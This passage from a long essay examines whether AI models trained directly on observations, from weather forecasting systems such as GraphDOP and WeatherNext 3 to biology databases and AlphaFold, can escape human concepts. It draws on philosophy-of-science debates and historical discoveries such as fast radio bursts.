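| Temperature about 1.5 km up | Northern hemisphere outside the tropics | About level for 24 to 36 hours, then worse |
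| Pressure pattern about 5.5 km up and wind about 12 km up | Northern hemisphere outside the tropics | About level for 24 to 36 hours, then clearly worse |
| Temperature about 1.5 km up and pressure pattern about 5.5 km up | Tropics | Especially good for the first five days |

GraphDOP's errors were higher in winter, which Boucher and colleagues attribute to weather that is harder to forecast and a lack of observations of winter conditions such as snow. In the April 2026 talk, they add that GraphDOP's errors still grow faster than those of traditional systems. The physics model therefore seems most helpful high in the atmosphere and several days ahead, and most harmful near the ground, where its treatment of the surface is crude and thermometers are plentiful.

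Squared-error scores can also favor blurry forecasts. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns, with equal probability, and we represent a storm as 1 and calm weather as 0. A forecast that puts the storm in one town is right half the time, with an error of 0, and wrong half the time, with an error of 1 in each town, so its total squared error averages 1. A forecast of 0.5 for both towns always has a total squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. It scores better, although it describes weather that will never happen. GraphDOP's maps get smoother at longer lead times, and Alexe and colleagues attribute this to the squared error.

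GraphDOP's advantage on two satellite channels sensitive to moisture in the lower atmosphere is probably real and not an effect of blurring, because running the IFS at a similarly coarse resolution didn't reduce its errors on those channels.

### What GraphDOP uses to make a forecast

Forecasting centres have long had tools for tracing a forecast back to the observations behind it. Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues applied these tools to a smaller version of GraphDOP that used fewer instruments (*Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, 2025). They held the trained network fixed and calculated how much each forecast would change if a given input reading changed slightly.

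One test used the weather station on Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean. Early in training, the temperature forecast there depended only weakly on satellite readings. By the end, it depended strongly on those taken to the west of the island, which makes sense because the wind around Antarctica blows from the west.

Another test examined forecasts of a storm that hit Ireland on 8 November 2022. For a forecast made one day ahead, the satellite humidity readings that most affected the predicted pressure in Ireland were just to the west, where the storm was at the time. For forecasts made two and three days ahead, the most important readings were farther west, around the low-pressure systems present at those times. Nobody had programmed the network with the knowledge that weather systems move or that water vapour shows where air is going, but engineers had built in a preference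 for nearby causes by limiting how far information can travel in each layer.

The team also estimated whether each type of observation made forecasts better or worse, and found that most made them better. At balloon stations on the Antarctic coast, balloon measurements mattered slightly more than satellite measurements for one-day temperature forecasts, but after four days the satellite measurements mattered more. Pressure readings from remote oceans helped more than readings from densely observed Europe. Two microwave channels that mix signals from the surface and the atmosphere increased the error, perhaps because GraphDOP couldn't separate the two.

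Laloyaux and colleagues conclude that GraphDOP captures real physical processes, although they call their comparison with the equations of fluid motion "arguably speculations". There is good evidence that the forecasts depend on the right places for the right sort of reason. But meteorologists judged the reasons by whether they matched existing meteorological knowledge, so this test was better suited to confirming known physics than to finding anything new.

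GraphDOP also learned how a satellite's viewing angle affects its readings. An instrument pointed to the side measures through more air than one pointed straight down, which changes its readings. GraphDOP's predictions reproduce this effect, and they changed accordingly when the team set the viewing angle to zero for the same readings.

### Rebuilding the past without ERA5

ECMWF has since trained another model, AIFS-DOP, to reconstruct past weather from observations. ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* describes a prototype covering 1981 to 2022, with a global map every six hours at a resolution of about 112 kilometres. The model estimates each map from the preceding 30 hours of observations and was never trained to match a reanalysis. Once trained, it produced all 42 years of maps in one working day.

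AIFS-DOP's output looks a lot like ERA5. It includes the jet streams, the storm tracks, El Niño, the effects of major volcanic eruptions and the long-term warming. The balance between wind and pressure is also roughly right, including how it varies with latitude as the effect of the Earth's rotation changes. AIFS-DOP had to learn this balance from the data, whereas a physics model gets it from its equations.

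The team then compared both records with observations that neither had used. For high-altitude winds, AIFS-DOP's errors were close to ERA5's at the same resolution. For some surface variables, its errors fell between those of ERA5 and ERA5's predecessor. AIFS-DOP was too humid in very dry air, such as over the poles, and made hurricanes too weak, as any model with such a coarse grid would.

This agreement is also evidence about ERA5. The two systems get many of their observations from the same kinds of instrument, but only ERA5 uses equations of motion. Features that appear in both are therefore unlikely to come from those equations, although instrument errors could still affect both. Isaac makes the same argument on a larger scale about the Avogadro constant.

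### Two more systems trained on observations

The US weather agency NOAA has built a similar research prototype, *OCELOT* (Gholoubi, McLaren and colleagues, 2026), trained on observations from 2015 to 2023 and tested on all of 2025. It forecasts only 12 hours ahead. Its error for two-metre temperature rose from about 3.2 K at three hours to 3.6 K at 12 hours. NOAA's physics-based global model was more accurate throughout, while simply repeating the last reading from the same place gave an error of more than 6 K by 12 hours. That method is easy to beat at 12 hours, because it often uses a daytime temperature to predict a night-time one. Gholoubi and colleagues chose a small network and haven't compared it directly with GraphDOP, so their results are better evidence that a second group can make the approach work than of how accurate it can become.

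The strongest short-range results come from ObsCast, a regional system from Microsoft. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues trained it without any output from a physics model (*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, 2026). They first trained an analysis network to predict the reading at a weather station from satellites, radar and other nearby stations. They then used that network to produce complete hourly maps at a resolution of about 5 kilometres, and trained a forecasting network to predict those maps up to 18 hours ahead.

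Over the United States, ObsCast had lower errors than three physics-based systems for temperature, humidity and wind near the ground at almost every lead time. The main exception was temperature forecasts more than 14 hours ahead, where NOAA's high-resolution regional model was slightly better at the stations. ObsCast's advantage for rain lasted four to eight hours. It did worse than NOAA's regional model along the northern border at longer lead times, probably because it doesn't simulate the weather arriving from Canada. Results over Europe were similar.

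Zhao and colleagues kept about 800 US stations out of training to test whether the analysis network had just memorised places. Its temperature error was 11.2% lower than that of NOAA's standard surface analysis at the stations used in training, and 5.9% lower at the withheld stations. For dew point, the advantage fell from 12.9% to 2.9%. They take the remaining advantage as a sign that the network learned the underlying physics. It clearly learned something that carries over to new places, but roughly half of the temperature gain seems to have been specific to the training stations.

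ObsCast's maps still depend on a model, since a network filled in most of the values, but they involve no equation of motion. The forecasting network inherits the first network's mistakes, just as other models inherit ERA5's. One of the tests scores its forecasts against those maps, which gives it an advantage over competing models.

### Observations in, physics in the answer

A weather model that reads observations directly can still depend on a physics model through its training data. HealDA, from NVIDIA and partners, uses 24 hours of satellite and other readings to produce a map of the atmosphere in under a second. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, trained it to reproduce ERA5, which combines observations with a physics model. If a thermometer was right and ERA5 was wrong, training would penalise HealDA for matching the thermometer, so a version that reproduced ERA5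 perfectly would have all of its errors.

Gupta and colleagues used HealDA's maps to start several existing AI forecasting models. The forecasts lost less than a day of useful range compared with starting from ERA5. That is about what one would expect, because errors in weather forecasts roughly double each day:

error after t days ≈ starting error × 2ᵗ

Doubling the starting error has the same effect as adding one day to t. The team estimates that current AI systems for this task, including HealDA, have about twice ERA5's error.

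They also found that the way a model is scored can shift its apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours. A 24-hour improvement would normally take a decade of traditional model development. One cause is scoring each system against its own analysis, which favours whichever system has the blurrier analysis. A related problem appears in the first paper, where GraphDOP's temperature forecasts were much less accurate when judged against ERA5's temperature maps than against thermometers. Treating the ERA5 reanalysis as the truth means counting some of its errors against a model that avoided them.

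Google's WeatherNext 3, from September 2026, combines the two sources. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (*WeatherNext 3*, 2026) trained it on ERA5 and ECMWF's more recent operational data, then added hourly satellite images, station readings, satellite-based rainfall estimates and records of tropical cyclones. It is now the state of the art for global forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* says that the model "learns directly from real-time observations", which is true but omits the analyses that it also learns from and starts its forecasts from.

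The stations were too unevenly spread to train on alone. Rasp and colleagues noticed strong biases in the Andes, the Himalayas and some polar seas. They reduced these biases by adding 2,000 "pseudo-stations" an hour at random locations, with readings taken from ERA5 or ECMWF's forecasts. This didn't reduce accuracy at real stations kept out of training. In the places with the fewest measurements, the training data therefore came from the physics model. Comparison with the physics model may also have been the main way to tell that the biases had shrunk.

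Google reports that WeatherNext 3 cuts errors in rainfall forecasts by up to 50% compared with physics-based models, as measured against IMERG, a NASA rainfall estimate. IMERG was among the training targets for WeatherNext 3 but not for the physics-based models, so some of this gain comes from learning IMERG's biases. Rasp and colleagues themselves found that another rainfall estimate, made with a separate AI model, matches radar and rain gauges better than IMERG does.

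A newer system, *Vernier* (2026), produces surface forecasts on a 100-metre grid and uses WeatherNext 3 as one of its comparisons. According to the paper, WeatherNext 3 mixes two kinds of training data, with temperature and dew point coming from the part of the network trained on stations and 10-metre wind from the part trained on analyses.

### What people still decide

GraphDOP's developers tried hard to keep physics models out of the data. For example, they excluded wind estimates made by tracking clouds in satellite images, because working out a cloud's height usually requires a weather model. Even so, the data retain much of the human framing.

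The satellite data are "Level-1" products, so engineers have already calibrated the measurements and matched them to places on Earth. They have used the physics of radiation to convert the instrument's raw signal into a brightness temperature, the temperature at which an ideal emitter would give off the same radiation. For wave height, the team used more heavily processed data, which others had derived from radar echoes.

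Quality control also brought a little of ERA5 into the first GraphDOP dataset. For some conventional observations, this step removed readings that differed too much from the reanalysis. The filter was lenient, but like ERA5's own screening, it could reject correct readings. Alexe and colleagues expected to remove it later. OCELOT has no such filter. It relies on data providers' warnings and on simple theoretical rules that few people would want to drop, such as that the dew point can't be higher than the air temperature.

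People also decided where to put the stations. One of the networks behind WeatherNext 3 consists of about 5,000 airport stations, because pilots need to know the weather at airports. ObsCast learned only from stations on land and makes no forecasts over the sea.

Finally, people choose the variables. GraphDOP can predict only what the instruments in its data have measured. It forecast a rapid Arctic freeze ten days ahead as the microwave radiation a satellite would record, but it couldn't predict what fraction of the sea was ice because nobody had supplied that quantity. Its internal state may well have contained the information. Similarly, the scores cover temperature at two metres and wind at ten metres because meteorologists agreed long ago to measure them at those heights.

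### What a difference in skill measures

If two weather models differed only in whether their training data included a physics model's estimates, the difference in their forecast errors would show how much those estimates helped or hurt. Better forecasts from the model trained without them would mean that the physics model's assumptions had done more harm than good for that variable, place and lead time, and worse forecasts would mean the opposite.

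No comparison so far is that well controlled. Most compare an observation-trained network with a physics-based forecast, rather than with the same network trained on reanalysis. GraphDOP was first trained on 18 years of data, while most reanalysis-trained models use about 40. It also uses only 12 hours of observations at a time, whereas a traditional system carries information forward from earlier windows. Some of its weakness beyond the second day could therefore come from lacking that earlier information. *Learning from nature* (Lean, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) offers a further reason to prefer observations alone: mixing them with reanalysis can give a network contradictory signals. WeatherNext 3's success suggests that this problem is manageable, at least in a large model.

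Even a clean comparison would be weak evidence about new concepts, because a network can beat the IFS with familiar ones, for example by learning that a certain valley gets colder on clear nights than a coarse grid predicts. A network could also represent something that meteorology has no name for without scoring any better, if it had little effect on the scored variables. Laloyaux and colleagues' method comes closer to a test for new concepts, because it examines what a forecast depends on. They found that certain infrared channels matter little to the overall forecast error but much more to the temperatures measured by a few balloons around Antarctica, and they can't explain why.

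## Labels, categories and the assumptions of the learning system

A thermometer reading enters a weather model labelled with a place, a time and an instrument. Many results in biology are also labelled with what they are supposed to be about. A biologist studying how hearts form can't read millions of papers, so curators file results under agreed terms. A model trained on such a database learns from the terms as well as the results.

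Leonelli (2012), in *Classificatory Theory in Data-Intensive Science*, examines the best-known set of these terms, the Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do. Each term, such as "nucleus", names a biological phenomenon, and curators file data about that phenomenon under it. Predefined relations link the terms, so that a nuclear membrane "is a" membrane and a membrane is "part of" a cell. One can therefore read the network as a list of claims about biology, and Leonelli argues that it is a kind of theory. Some of the biologists she spoke to resisted this idea at first, because they expected a theory to contain new claims, and the Gene Ontology is supposed to contain only what biologists already agree on.

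Curators of scientific databases leave out terms for things nobody is studying, because they would have no data to file under them. Results that bear on an unnamed phenomenon end up under other headings or under none, which makes these databases difficult to use for anyone hoping to get past human concepts.

### An entry in the Gene Ontology

*Gene Ontology annotations* (Hill, Smith and colleagues, 2008) follows one entry from the laboratory to the database. Experimenters compared mouse embryos that had working copies of the gene *Shh* with embryos that had none. At 16.5 days, the embryos without working copies had malformed outflow tracts, the passages through which blood leaves the heart. A curator read the published study and added a line to the database. The line's main fields are the gene (*Shh*), the term ("heart development"), a code for the type of evidence (IMP, meaning that someone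 inferred the link from what goes wrong in a mutant) and a reference to the study.

The line leaves out the photographs and the shape of the malformed vessels. It also generalizes from the particular embryos the experimenters saw to the gene and heart development in general. Curators also use their own knowledge to decide what to enter. If disabling a gene that every cell needs leads to a deformed limb, a curator may conclude that unhealthy cells caused the deformity and that the gene has no special role in shaping limbs. This is probably right in most cases, but a model trained on the database gets only the curator's decision and can't reassess it.

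Observations can also change the terms, though in the two examples here a person had to notice that the category didn't fit. The Gene Ontology once classed serotonin secretion as a kind of neurotransmitter secretion. Then a curator entered a study showing that immune cells also secrete serotonin, which doesn't act as a neurotransmitter in that case, and the consortium removed the link. Leonelli watched a similar correction at a meeting about the word "pathogen". Immunologists wanted to treat pathogens as separate from the parts of a host's cell, but other biologists pointed to microbes that are both parasites and useful partners of the same plant, and the group changed the category.

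The Gene Ontology's vocabulary is still changing quickly. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) counts 39,906 terms and more than 1.1 million entries based on experiments. Over three years the consortium added 768 terms and withdrew 4,173, partly to simplify the system and remove redundancy. Developers use the Gene Ontology to train and check AI models. A model trained on the 2022 release to match genes with terms would have learned thousands of categories that the consortium has since withdrawn.

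Gaps in the database cause a different problem. Gene Ontology's *Introduction to GO annotations* warns that a gene with no entry for a function may still have that function. Suppose 100 genes take part in some process and curators have recorded 40 of them. If developers treat every blank as a "no", a model that correctly names all 100 will seem to be wrong about 60, while a model that names only the recorded 40 will get a perfect score. Training would then reward the model for leaving out genes that biologists have neglected.

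### Training without labels

Self-supervised learning removes the labels. A network could receive only the photographs of hearts, without the curator's line about *Shh*, and learn to fill in patches that had been hidden. It might learn the shape of the outflow tract, or some regularity in hearts that has no name. A curator's mistake about heart development couldn't affect the network, because it would be trained without the curator's work.

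People would still have chosen which data to include, by breeding mice without *Shh* and photographing the embryos at 16.5 days. They would also have chosen the format, including the magnification and pixel size. In *What Distinguishes Data from Models?*, Leonelli follows plant images through seven stages of processing and argues that when researchers decide what counts as usable data, they limit which phenomena they can later study.

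Engineers also choose the training objective. Suppose they measure brightness from 0 to 1 and train the network to minimise the average squared error over all pixels. If a thin vessel wall covers 1% of the image and the network gets its brightness wrong by 0.3, the error adds 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.0009 to the average. Making the whole image 0.03 too bright adds the same amount, since 0.03² is also 0.0009. The objective therefore penalises both errors equally, although a heart specialist would care far more about the vessel.

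Researchers usually bring labels back when they test the model. The AION-1 team, for example, used known stellar temperatures to check what the network had learned. Such tests are sensible, but engineers who keep whichever version scores best on them will tend to choose networks that represent quantities astronomers already use.

Methods that use no labels can also produce categories of their own. Biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells, then use software to draw the cells as points on a flat map, where clusters may suggest cell types. Andrews reports that people promote this method as data-driven and largely free of human input. The computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a shape they knew. The shape wasn't visible in the resulting map, which showed groups that weren't in the original.

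Some distortion is unavoidable when software plots cells on a flat page. Three points on a sheet of paper can all be the same distance from each other, but four can't. If four cells are all equally different from each other, the software has to draw some of them closer together than others. Its rule for doing this can make two cells look like members of one type, even though the rule isn't based on biology and no biologist chose the type.

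### The dispute over theory

Andrews uses the cell maps to warn that scientists who believe their methods are free of theory fail to check their assumptions. More broadly, Andrews argues that no machine learning in science is theory-free. Machine learning is a form of induction, meaning it draws conclusions about other cases from a limited number of them. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that observations alone can't justify this step. Even treating two experiences as examples of the same thing requires some concept of that thing. Andrews concludes that theory has to enter somewhere, and finds it in how people pose the problem, collect the data, design and train the model, and judge the results.

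Termine, Ratti and Facchini reply in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* that one part of this process doesn't need domain theory, by which they mean a science's vocabulary and background assumptions as well as its laws and models. They call a step in building a machine-learning model "theory-indifferent" if people can carry it out without any domain theory.

They contrast neural networks with the SIR model, a set of equations for epidemics that divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected, or removed by recovery or death. Epidemiologists wrote the equations using what they knew about contagion, and need data only to estimate how quickly people catch the disease and how quickly they recover or die. By contrast, an engineer who has built a network to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans could retrain it to find arthritis in knee scans of a similar format.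 If the network weren't accurate enough, the engineer could adjust its settings without learning anything about knees.

Termine and colleagues accept that domain theory can still enter the finished model with the data, even when nobody used it to build the model. They call this theory-infection. The *Shh* entry would infect a model this way. They also agree with Andrews that scientists need domain theory to use a trained model. The disagreement is therefore about how people build the model once they have the data.

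Part of the disagreement is only about the word "theory". Andrews counts the choice of a class of models as a theoretical assumption. Termine and colleagues say that ideas from the mathematics of learning could reasonably count as theory, but they leave those ideas aside. If an engineer chooses a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image, that choice involves theory by Andrews's definition but not by the one Termine and colleagues use. They could still all agree on everything the engineer did.

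They do disagree about why these models succeed. Andrews thinks ambitious uses of machine learning in science have worked because of the concepts people put into them. Termine and colleagues think engineers commonly build accurate models without domain theory. Their evidence includes research on psychiatric disorders, where older systems relied on features that neuroscientists had selected from brain scans, such as the thickness of the cortex. Newer networks learn their own features from the pixels, and these may have no clear meaning for experts.

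Termine and colleagues measure accuracy on new cases from the same distribution as the training data. Scans from a different kind of machine, or an effect that nobody has recorded, may fall outside that distribution. They report that some researchers think domain theory would make models more reliable in such situations, while others point to the success of general-purpose models. They think philosophers should ask whether machine learning ought to depend on theory, instead of whether it must.

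They also make their conclusion easier to reach by leaving data collection and curation out of model building. They separate the two because different people usually do them and many models can share one dataset. But the engineer who knows nothing about knees still needs scans that somebody has labelled as showing arthritis or not, and those labels depend on medical theory. Whether the engineer or the doctor supplied the concept makes no difference to whether AI can go beyond human concepts.

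### Can a model with few concepts explain anything?

The philosophers Florian Boge and Mieke Boon have nearly the opposite worry, that trained networks contain too little theory. Boge, whom Andrews quotes, says that people who build a simulation begin by conceptualising what they want to study, whereas people who use deep learning begin by conceptualising the data. He concludes that the resulting model is "conceptually too poor to provide an understanding of underlying mechanisms". Boon (2020), in *How scientists are brought back into science*, argues that models derived by machines from data cannot replace human scientific knowledge, because we can learn nothing meaningful about the world from such opaque models.

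If they are right, a network that is trained on measurements and escapes human concepts might predict well but leave scientists with nothing they could understand.

Norelli, Votsis and Williamson, in *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning*, argue that a trained model can sometimes function as a theory, because people derive it from data and use it to make predictions, and new data can count for or against it. One of their examples is a network that judged from lung scans whether small growths were cancerous. It could still do this on a dataset where the cancerous and harmless growths had been matched for size. This suggests that the network was using other features, perhaps texture or shape, and that size matters less than doctors had thought.

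That is at least the beginning of an explanation, and nobody had given the network a theory of cancer. But it learned from scans that people had labelled as cancerous or harmless, and the test worked because people already had the concept of size and could hold it constant. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes a related argument by the philosopher Emily Sullivan that people can learn from a model without fully understanding how it works if they have enough evidence connecting it to the real phenomenon. Boge and Boon seem right that accurate predictions explain little by themselves, but scientists can look for an explanation by experimenting on the network.

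### No free lunch

Andrews supports the argument about induction with the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. For example, suppose there are eight possible cases, each with the answer yes or no, and a learner has seen the answers to six. There are four possible combinations of answers for the other two, and all four fit what the learner has seen.

Whatever the learner predicts, it will get both answers right in one of these four worlds, one answer right in two of them, and neither right in the last. Its average is

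(2 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 1

or one correct answer out of two, which is what it could expect from tossing a coin. A learner that always bets against the pattern so far gets the same average. In general, if all possible worlds count equally, every learning method does equally well on the cases it hasn't seen.

The assumption that all worlds count equally is very strong, because almost all of them have no pattern to learn. Twenty yes-or-no measurements have 1,048,576 (2²⁰) possible combinations of results. A rule assigns a yes-or-no answer to each combination, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible rules. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ computer programs are shorter than 1,000 bits, so only a tiny share of the rules can be described that briefly. If the laws of nature had been drawn at random from all possible rules, human scientists would have made no progress either.

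Andrews describes the equal weighting as in a sense the reverse of Hume's "uniformity of nature", the idea that the world has regularities. He acknowledges that philosophers dispute what the theorem implies. The theorem does show that a learner has to favour some rules over others that fit the same data. This preference, called its inductive bias, has to suit the world the learner is in. But the theorem doesn't require the bias to refer to cells, stars or anything else that scientists have named. A preference for rules with short descriptions could be enough to do better than chance in a world where such rules are common.

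### Two variables that data can't tell apart

Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that even if a few independent variables produced a set of data, unlabelled data alone can't show which variables they were.

Suppose a computer draws discs that vary in size and brightness. Let a be a disc's size and b its brightness, both measured from the average. The two are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, which is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees to get two new variables:

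u = (a + b) / √2 and v = (b − a) / √2

A high u means that a disc is large and bright, and a high v means that it is small and bright. The probability density of a pair of values for a and b is

p(a, b) = (1 / 2π) × exp(−(a² + b²) / 2)

The density depends only on a² + b², the squared distance from the centre, and a rotation doesn't change distances. Since a² + b² = u² + v², the new variables have the same density as the old ones, so u and v are also independent standard Gaussians.

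Two accounts now explain the pictures equally well. In one, the computer picks a size and a brightness and draws the disc. In the other, it picks u and v, calculates the size as (u − v)/√2 and the brightness as (u + v)/√2, and draws the disc. Both accounts give every possible set of pictures the same probability, so more pictures can't favour either one.

This example relies on the Gaussian distribution looking the same from every direction. If size and brightness were each spread evenly between −1 and 1, the pairs of values would fill a square, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would make it a diamond. In the diamond, v must be zero whenever u is at its maximum, so u and v aren't independent. A learner that searched for independent variables using only rotations could recover the original axes, but it couldn't determine which one people call size. Locatello and colleagues' theorem is more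 general because it also allows curved transformations. With those, there are always other sets of independent variables that fit the data equally well.

A model that uses u and v loses no information, since anyone can calculate the size and brightness from them, and its predictions can be just as good. People may have good reasons to prefer size and brightness, for example because they can make a disc larger without making it brighter. But they would learn this by changing the discs, because a collection of finished pictures doesn't contain that information.

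The theorem therefore gives some support to both sides. Unlabelled data doesn't force a network to use human variables, so the network may well end up with others. But that doesn't show that those variables are closer to nature than ours.

### Assumptions and human concepts

A learning system's need for some assumptions doesn't mean it needs human concepts. People can build many kinds of assumptions into the system, and only some come from the science it is meant to learn about.

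| Assumption | Where it applies | Does it use concepts from the science? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with short descriptions are more likely | Any data | No |
| The hidden variables are independent | Any data | No |
| The same small pattern can appear anywhere in a picture | Images | No |
| Turning an object doesn't change its shape | Objects in space | Only geometry |
| Parts of a protein that change together during evolution are probably touching | Proteins | Yes, from biology |

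The no-free-lunch theorem supports Andrews's claim that a learner needs some assumption of this sort. The stronger claim about human concepts also requires that the assumption resemble the last row more than the first, which the theorem doesn't show.

Still, people choose even the most general assumptions, and these affect what a model finds. A system built to favor short descriptions may miss a real effect that requires a long description. A system with no concepts from biology can therefore be biased, as the false groups in the cell maps show.

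### What people built into AlphaFold

Andrews discusses AlphaFold 2, the 2021 version of the protein-structure predictor, and so do Termine and colleagues. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2 predicts where the protein's atoms will be from the order of its amino acids.

Andrews describes how the system first searches for similar proteins, often from other species, and lines up their sequences. This helps because amino acids that touch in the folded protein can evolve together. Suppose the amino acids at positions 20 and 75 touch. If a mutation makes one larger, the protein may work only if another mutation makes the other smaller. The two positions will then tend to change together across species, although they are far apart on the chain. The system can also use the known structures of a few similar proteins as templates.

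The network keeps one set of numbers for the aligned sequences and another for pairs of positions. It passes both through 48 blocks of calculations, in which each set helps refine the other. A final part converts the result into atom positions, using a method that works the same way however the molecule is rotated. The system then feeds its prediction back through the network. During training, engineers gave extra weight to the correct orientation of the amino acids, and later added a penalty for chemical bonds with the wrong geometry.

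The design therefore contains a good deal of biology and chemistry. People decided to supply related sequences, keep track of pairs of positions and penalise bad bonds. These choices mostly directed the network to relevant information. It still had to learn from the data which positions touch in a given protein and how chains fold.

The data contain human knowledge as well. Biologists chose which proteins to study, and many of the published structures partly reflect the standard bond lengths that fitting programs use. The main test of AlphaFold 2 compared its predictions with experimental structures, so errors in those structures could lower its score, just as errors in ERA5 can lower a weather model's score.

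Andrews takes AlphaFold 2 as evidence that machine learning succeeds in science by using theory. Termine and colleagues agree that its design is full of domain theory but deny that such theory is generally necessary. AlphaFold 2's success alone can't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't show that a model designed without biology would fail.

AlphaFold 2's successor, AlphaFold 3, offers a better test. Josh Abramson and colleagues, who described it in 2024, cut back the processing of related sequences and dropped both the penalty for implausible bonds and the special treatment of rotation in the final part of the model. It still predicted protein structures very well, and it could also handle DNA and many small molecules. So at least some of the theory in the earlier design was unnecessary, as Termine and colleagues would expect.

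But AlphaFold 3 still used related sequences, and it learned from the same public archive of structures. Without the penalty, it had to learn what a normal bond looks like from those structures, many of which had been fitted partly to textbook values. Chemists' knowledge of bonds still reached the model, but more of it came through the data.

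## What recorded data have shown that nobody was looking for

Data carry human knowledge into a model, but they can also contain things that nobody knew about at the time of recording. Scientists were finding such things long before machine learning.

### Results that went against the theory behind them

Priestley and Lavoisier observed the same changes in water level, but Priestley took them as a measure of phlogiston and Lavoisier as a measure of oxygen. They added nitric oxide, which combines with oxygen in the sample to form a gas that dissolves in water, so the water rises further when the sample contains more oxygen. This happened in Priestley's experiments too, although he didn't believe in oxygen. The two also gave similar figures for how long mice survived and candles burned in closed jars, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Lavoisier could keep using the results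 after he gave up phlogiston because both men reported heights and times, not just amounts of phlogiston.

Albert Michelson built his apparatus to measure how fast the Earth moves through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. The apparatus splits a beam of light, sends the two halves along arms at right angles, and recombines them to form a pattern of bright and dark fringes. If there were an ether, light would travel slightly further on a round trip along the direction of the Earth's motion than on one across it. For arms of length L, the difference is about

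L × v² / c²

where v is the Earth's speed through the ether and c is the speed of light. Turning the apparatus by 90 degrees swaps the arms, so the fringes should shift by twice this distance. The Earth circles the Sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, which makes v²/c² about 10⁻⁸. With 11-metre arms, the expected shift is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ metres, or about four-tenths of a wavelength. Michelson and Edward Morley found nothing like it in 1887, and physicists came to treat the result as evidence against the ether.

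Michelson's experiment made sense only if there was an ether to move through, but assuming one couldn't produce a shift. Boyd, in *Evidence Enriched*, repeats the philosopher Ronald Laymon's point that Michelson used simplified optics that contradicted the ether theory he was working with. Consistent optics would have changed the prediction only by terms of about v⁴/c⁴, or 10⁻¹⁶, and the apparatus could detect only effects of about 10⁻⁸ or larger. So even an assumption that contradicts the theory under test does no harm if its effect is too small for the instrument to detect.

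The philosopher James Woodward argues that Millikan's assumptions didn't guarantee his result either. Charges of 3.2, 4.8 and 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs are all multiples of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹, but the oil drops could have given charges with no common unit. But Millikan's handling of the results was less reassuring. On 16 April 1912 he wrote "Publish" beside the data for one drop, then calculated the charge, found that it disagreed with his other values, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or explained the omission. The historian Allan Franklin could describe this decades later because Millikan's notebook survived.

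These cases support the weak claim that measurements can reveal facts nobody has written down. People came up with the concepts that replaced phlogiston and the ether, so the cases don't support the strong claim that a model can form concepts people lack.

### A radio burst in an old survey

A pulsar is a spinning neutron star, the dense remnant of an exploded star, whose radio beam sweeps past the Earth at regular intervals. Jocelyn Bell Burnell discovered the first one in 1967 while recording the twinkling of quasars, the bright centres of distant galaxies. Lorimer, McLaughlin and Bailes (2024), in *The discovery and significance of fast radio bursts*, explain that astronomers soon found it more efficient to search for regularly repeating pulses than for single ones. By the 1970s, astronomers had mostly stopped looking for single pulses.

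Their recordings still contained enough detail to find them. Free electrons in space delay low radio frequencies more than high ones, which spreads a pulse out in time. The delay in seconds between two frequencies is about

Δt = 4150 × (1/f₁² − 1/f₂²) × DM

Here f₁ and f₂ are the lower and higher frequencies in megahertz, and DM, the dispersion measure, is the electron density added up along the path to the source, in parsecs per cubic centimetre. Astronomers have to undo this delay to see a pulse clearly, so they record many narrow frequency channels at very short intervals.

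The Parkes telescope in Australia had surveyed the Magellanic Clouds, two small galaxies near our own, and astronomers had already searched the data thoroughly for regular pulses. Maura McLaughlin and Jim Cordes had developed a way to search for single, extremely bright pulses, hoping to find pulsars in more distant galaxies. Duncan Lorimer and McLaughlin asked an undergraduate, Ash Narkevic, to inspect the results when this kind of search was run on the Parkes data. One plot showed a burst that didn't look like interference, a known pulsar or a signal too faint to trust.

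*A bright millisecond radio burst of extragalactic origin* (Lorimer, Bailes and colleagues, 2007) reported the discovery of the burst, which the telescope had recorded on 24 August 2001. It lasted less than 5 milliseconds and had a dispersion measure of 375. By the formula, its lowest recorded frequency (1,228.5 megahertz) should arrive 0.35 seconds after its highest (1,516.5 megahertz), and the signal followed the predicted curve closely. Electrons in the Milky Way would account for only about 25 of the 375 in that direction, so the source was probably far outside our galaxy, perhaps as much as 3 billion light years away.

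The team's software had rejected the strongest part of the evidence. The telescope observed 13 positions at once and at each one recorded a 0 or a 1 every millisecond in each of 96 channels. To remove interference, the software added up the 96 digits and discarded any millisecond whose total was too far from 48, which removed about 5% of the data. At one position the burst was so bright that the software flagged it as interference. The team first noticed the burst at neighbouring positions, where it was weaker, and then went back to the original recording.

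Astronomers had good reason to doubt the discovery for years. Another ninety hours of observing the same area showed no more bursts, and in 2011 astronomers found interference near the Parkes telescope that had a similar delay. In 2013 a team with better equipment reported four more bursts, and in 2017 astronomers traced a repeating source to a distant galaxy. By 2024 they knew of several thousand bursts.

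The 2007 paper predicted that similar bursts would appear in other surveys made with the same Parkes receiver, but that they would be hard to detect at around 400 megahertz, where scattering in space would smear them out in time. Yet *Four New Fast Radio Bursts Discovered in the Parkes 70-cm Pulsar Survey* (2022) reports four in recordings made at close to that frequency between 1991 and 1994. The original search of those recordings covered dispersion measures only up to the maximum expected from the Milky Way, and never above 777, so it would probably have missed a very distant source even if the source had pulsed regularly.

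Of these cases, this one best supports the hopeful view, because the recordings contained a class of object that nobody had identified. But theorists had discussed radio pulses from other galaxies since the early 1970s, and the search that found the burst was designed to find something similar.

### The ozone values that NASA flagged

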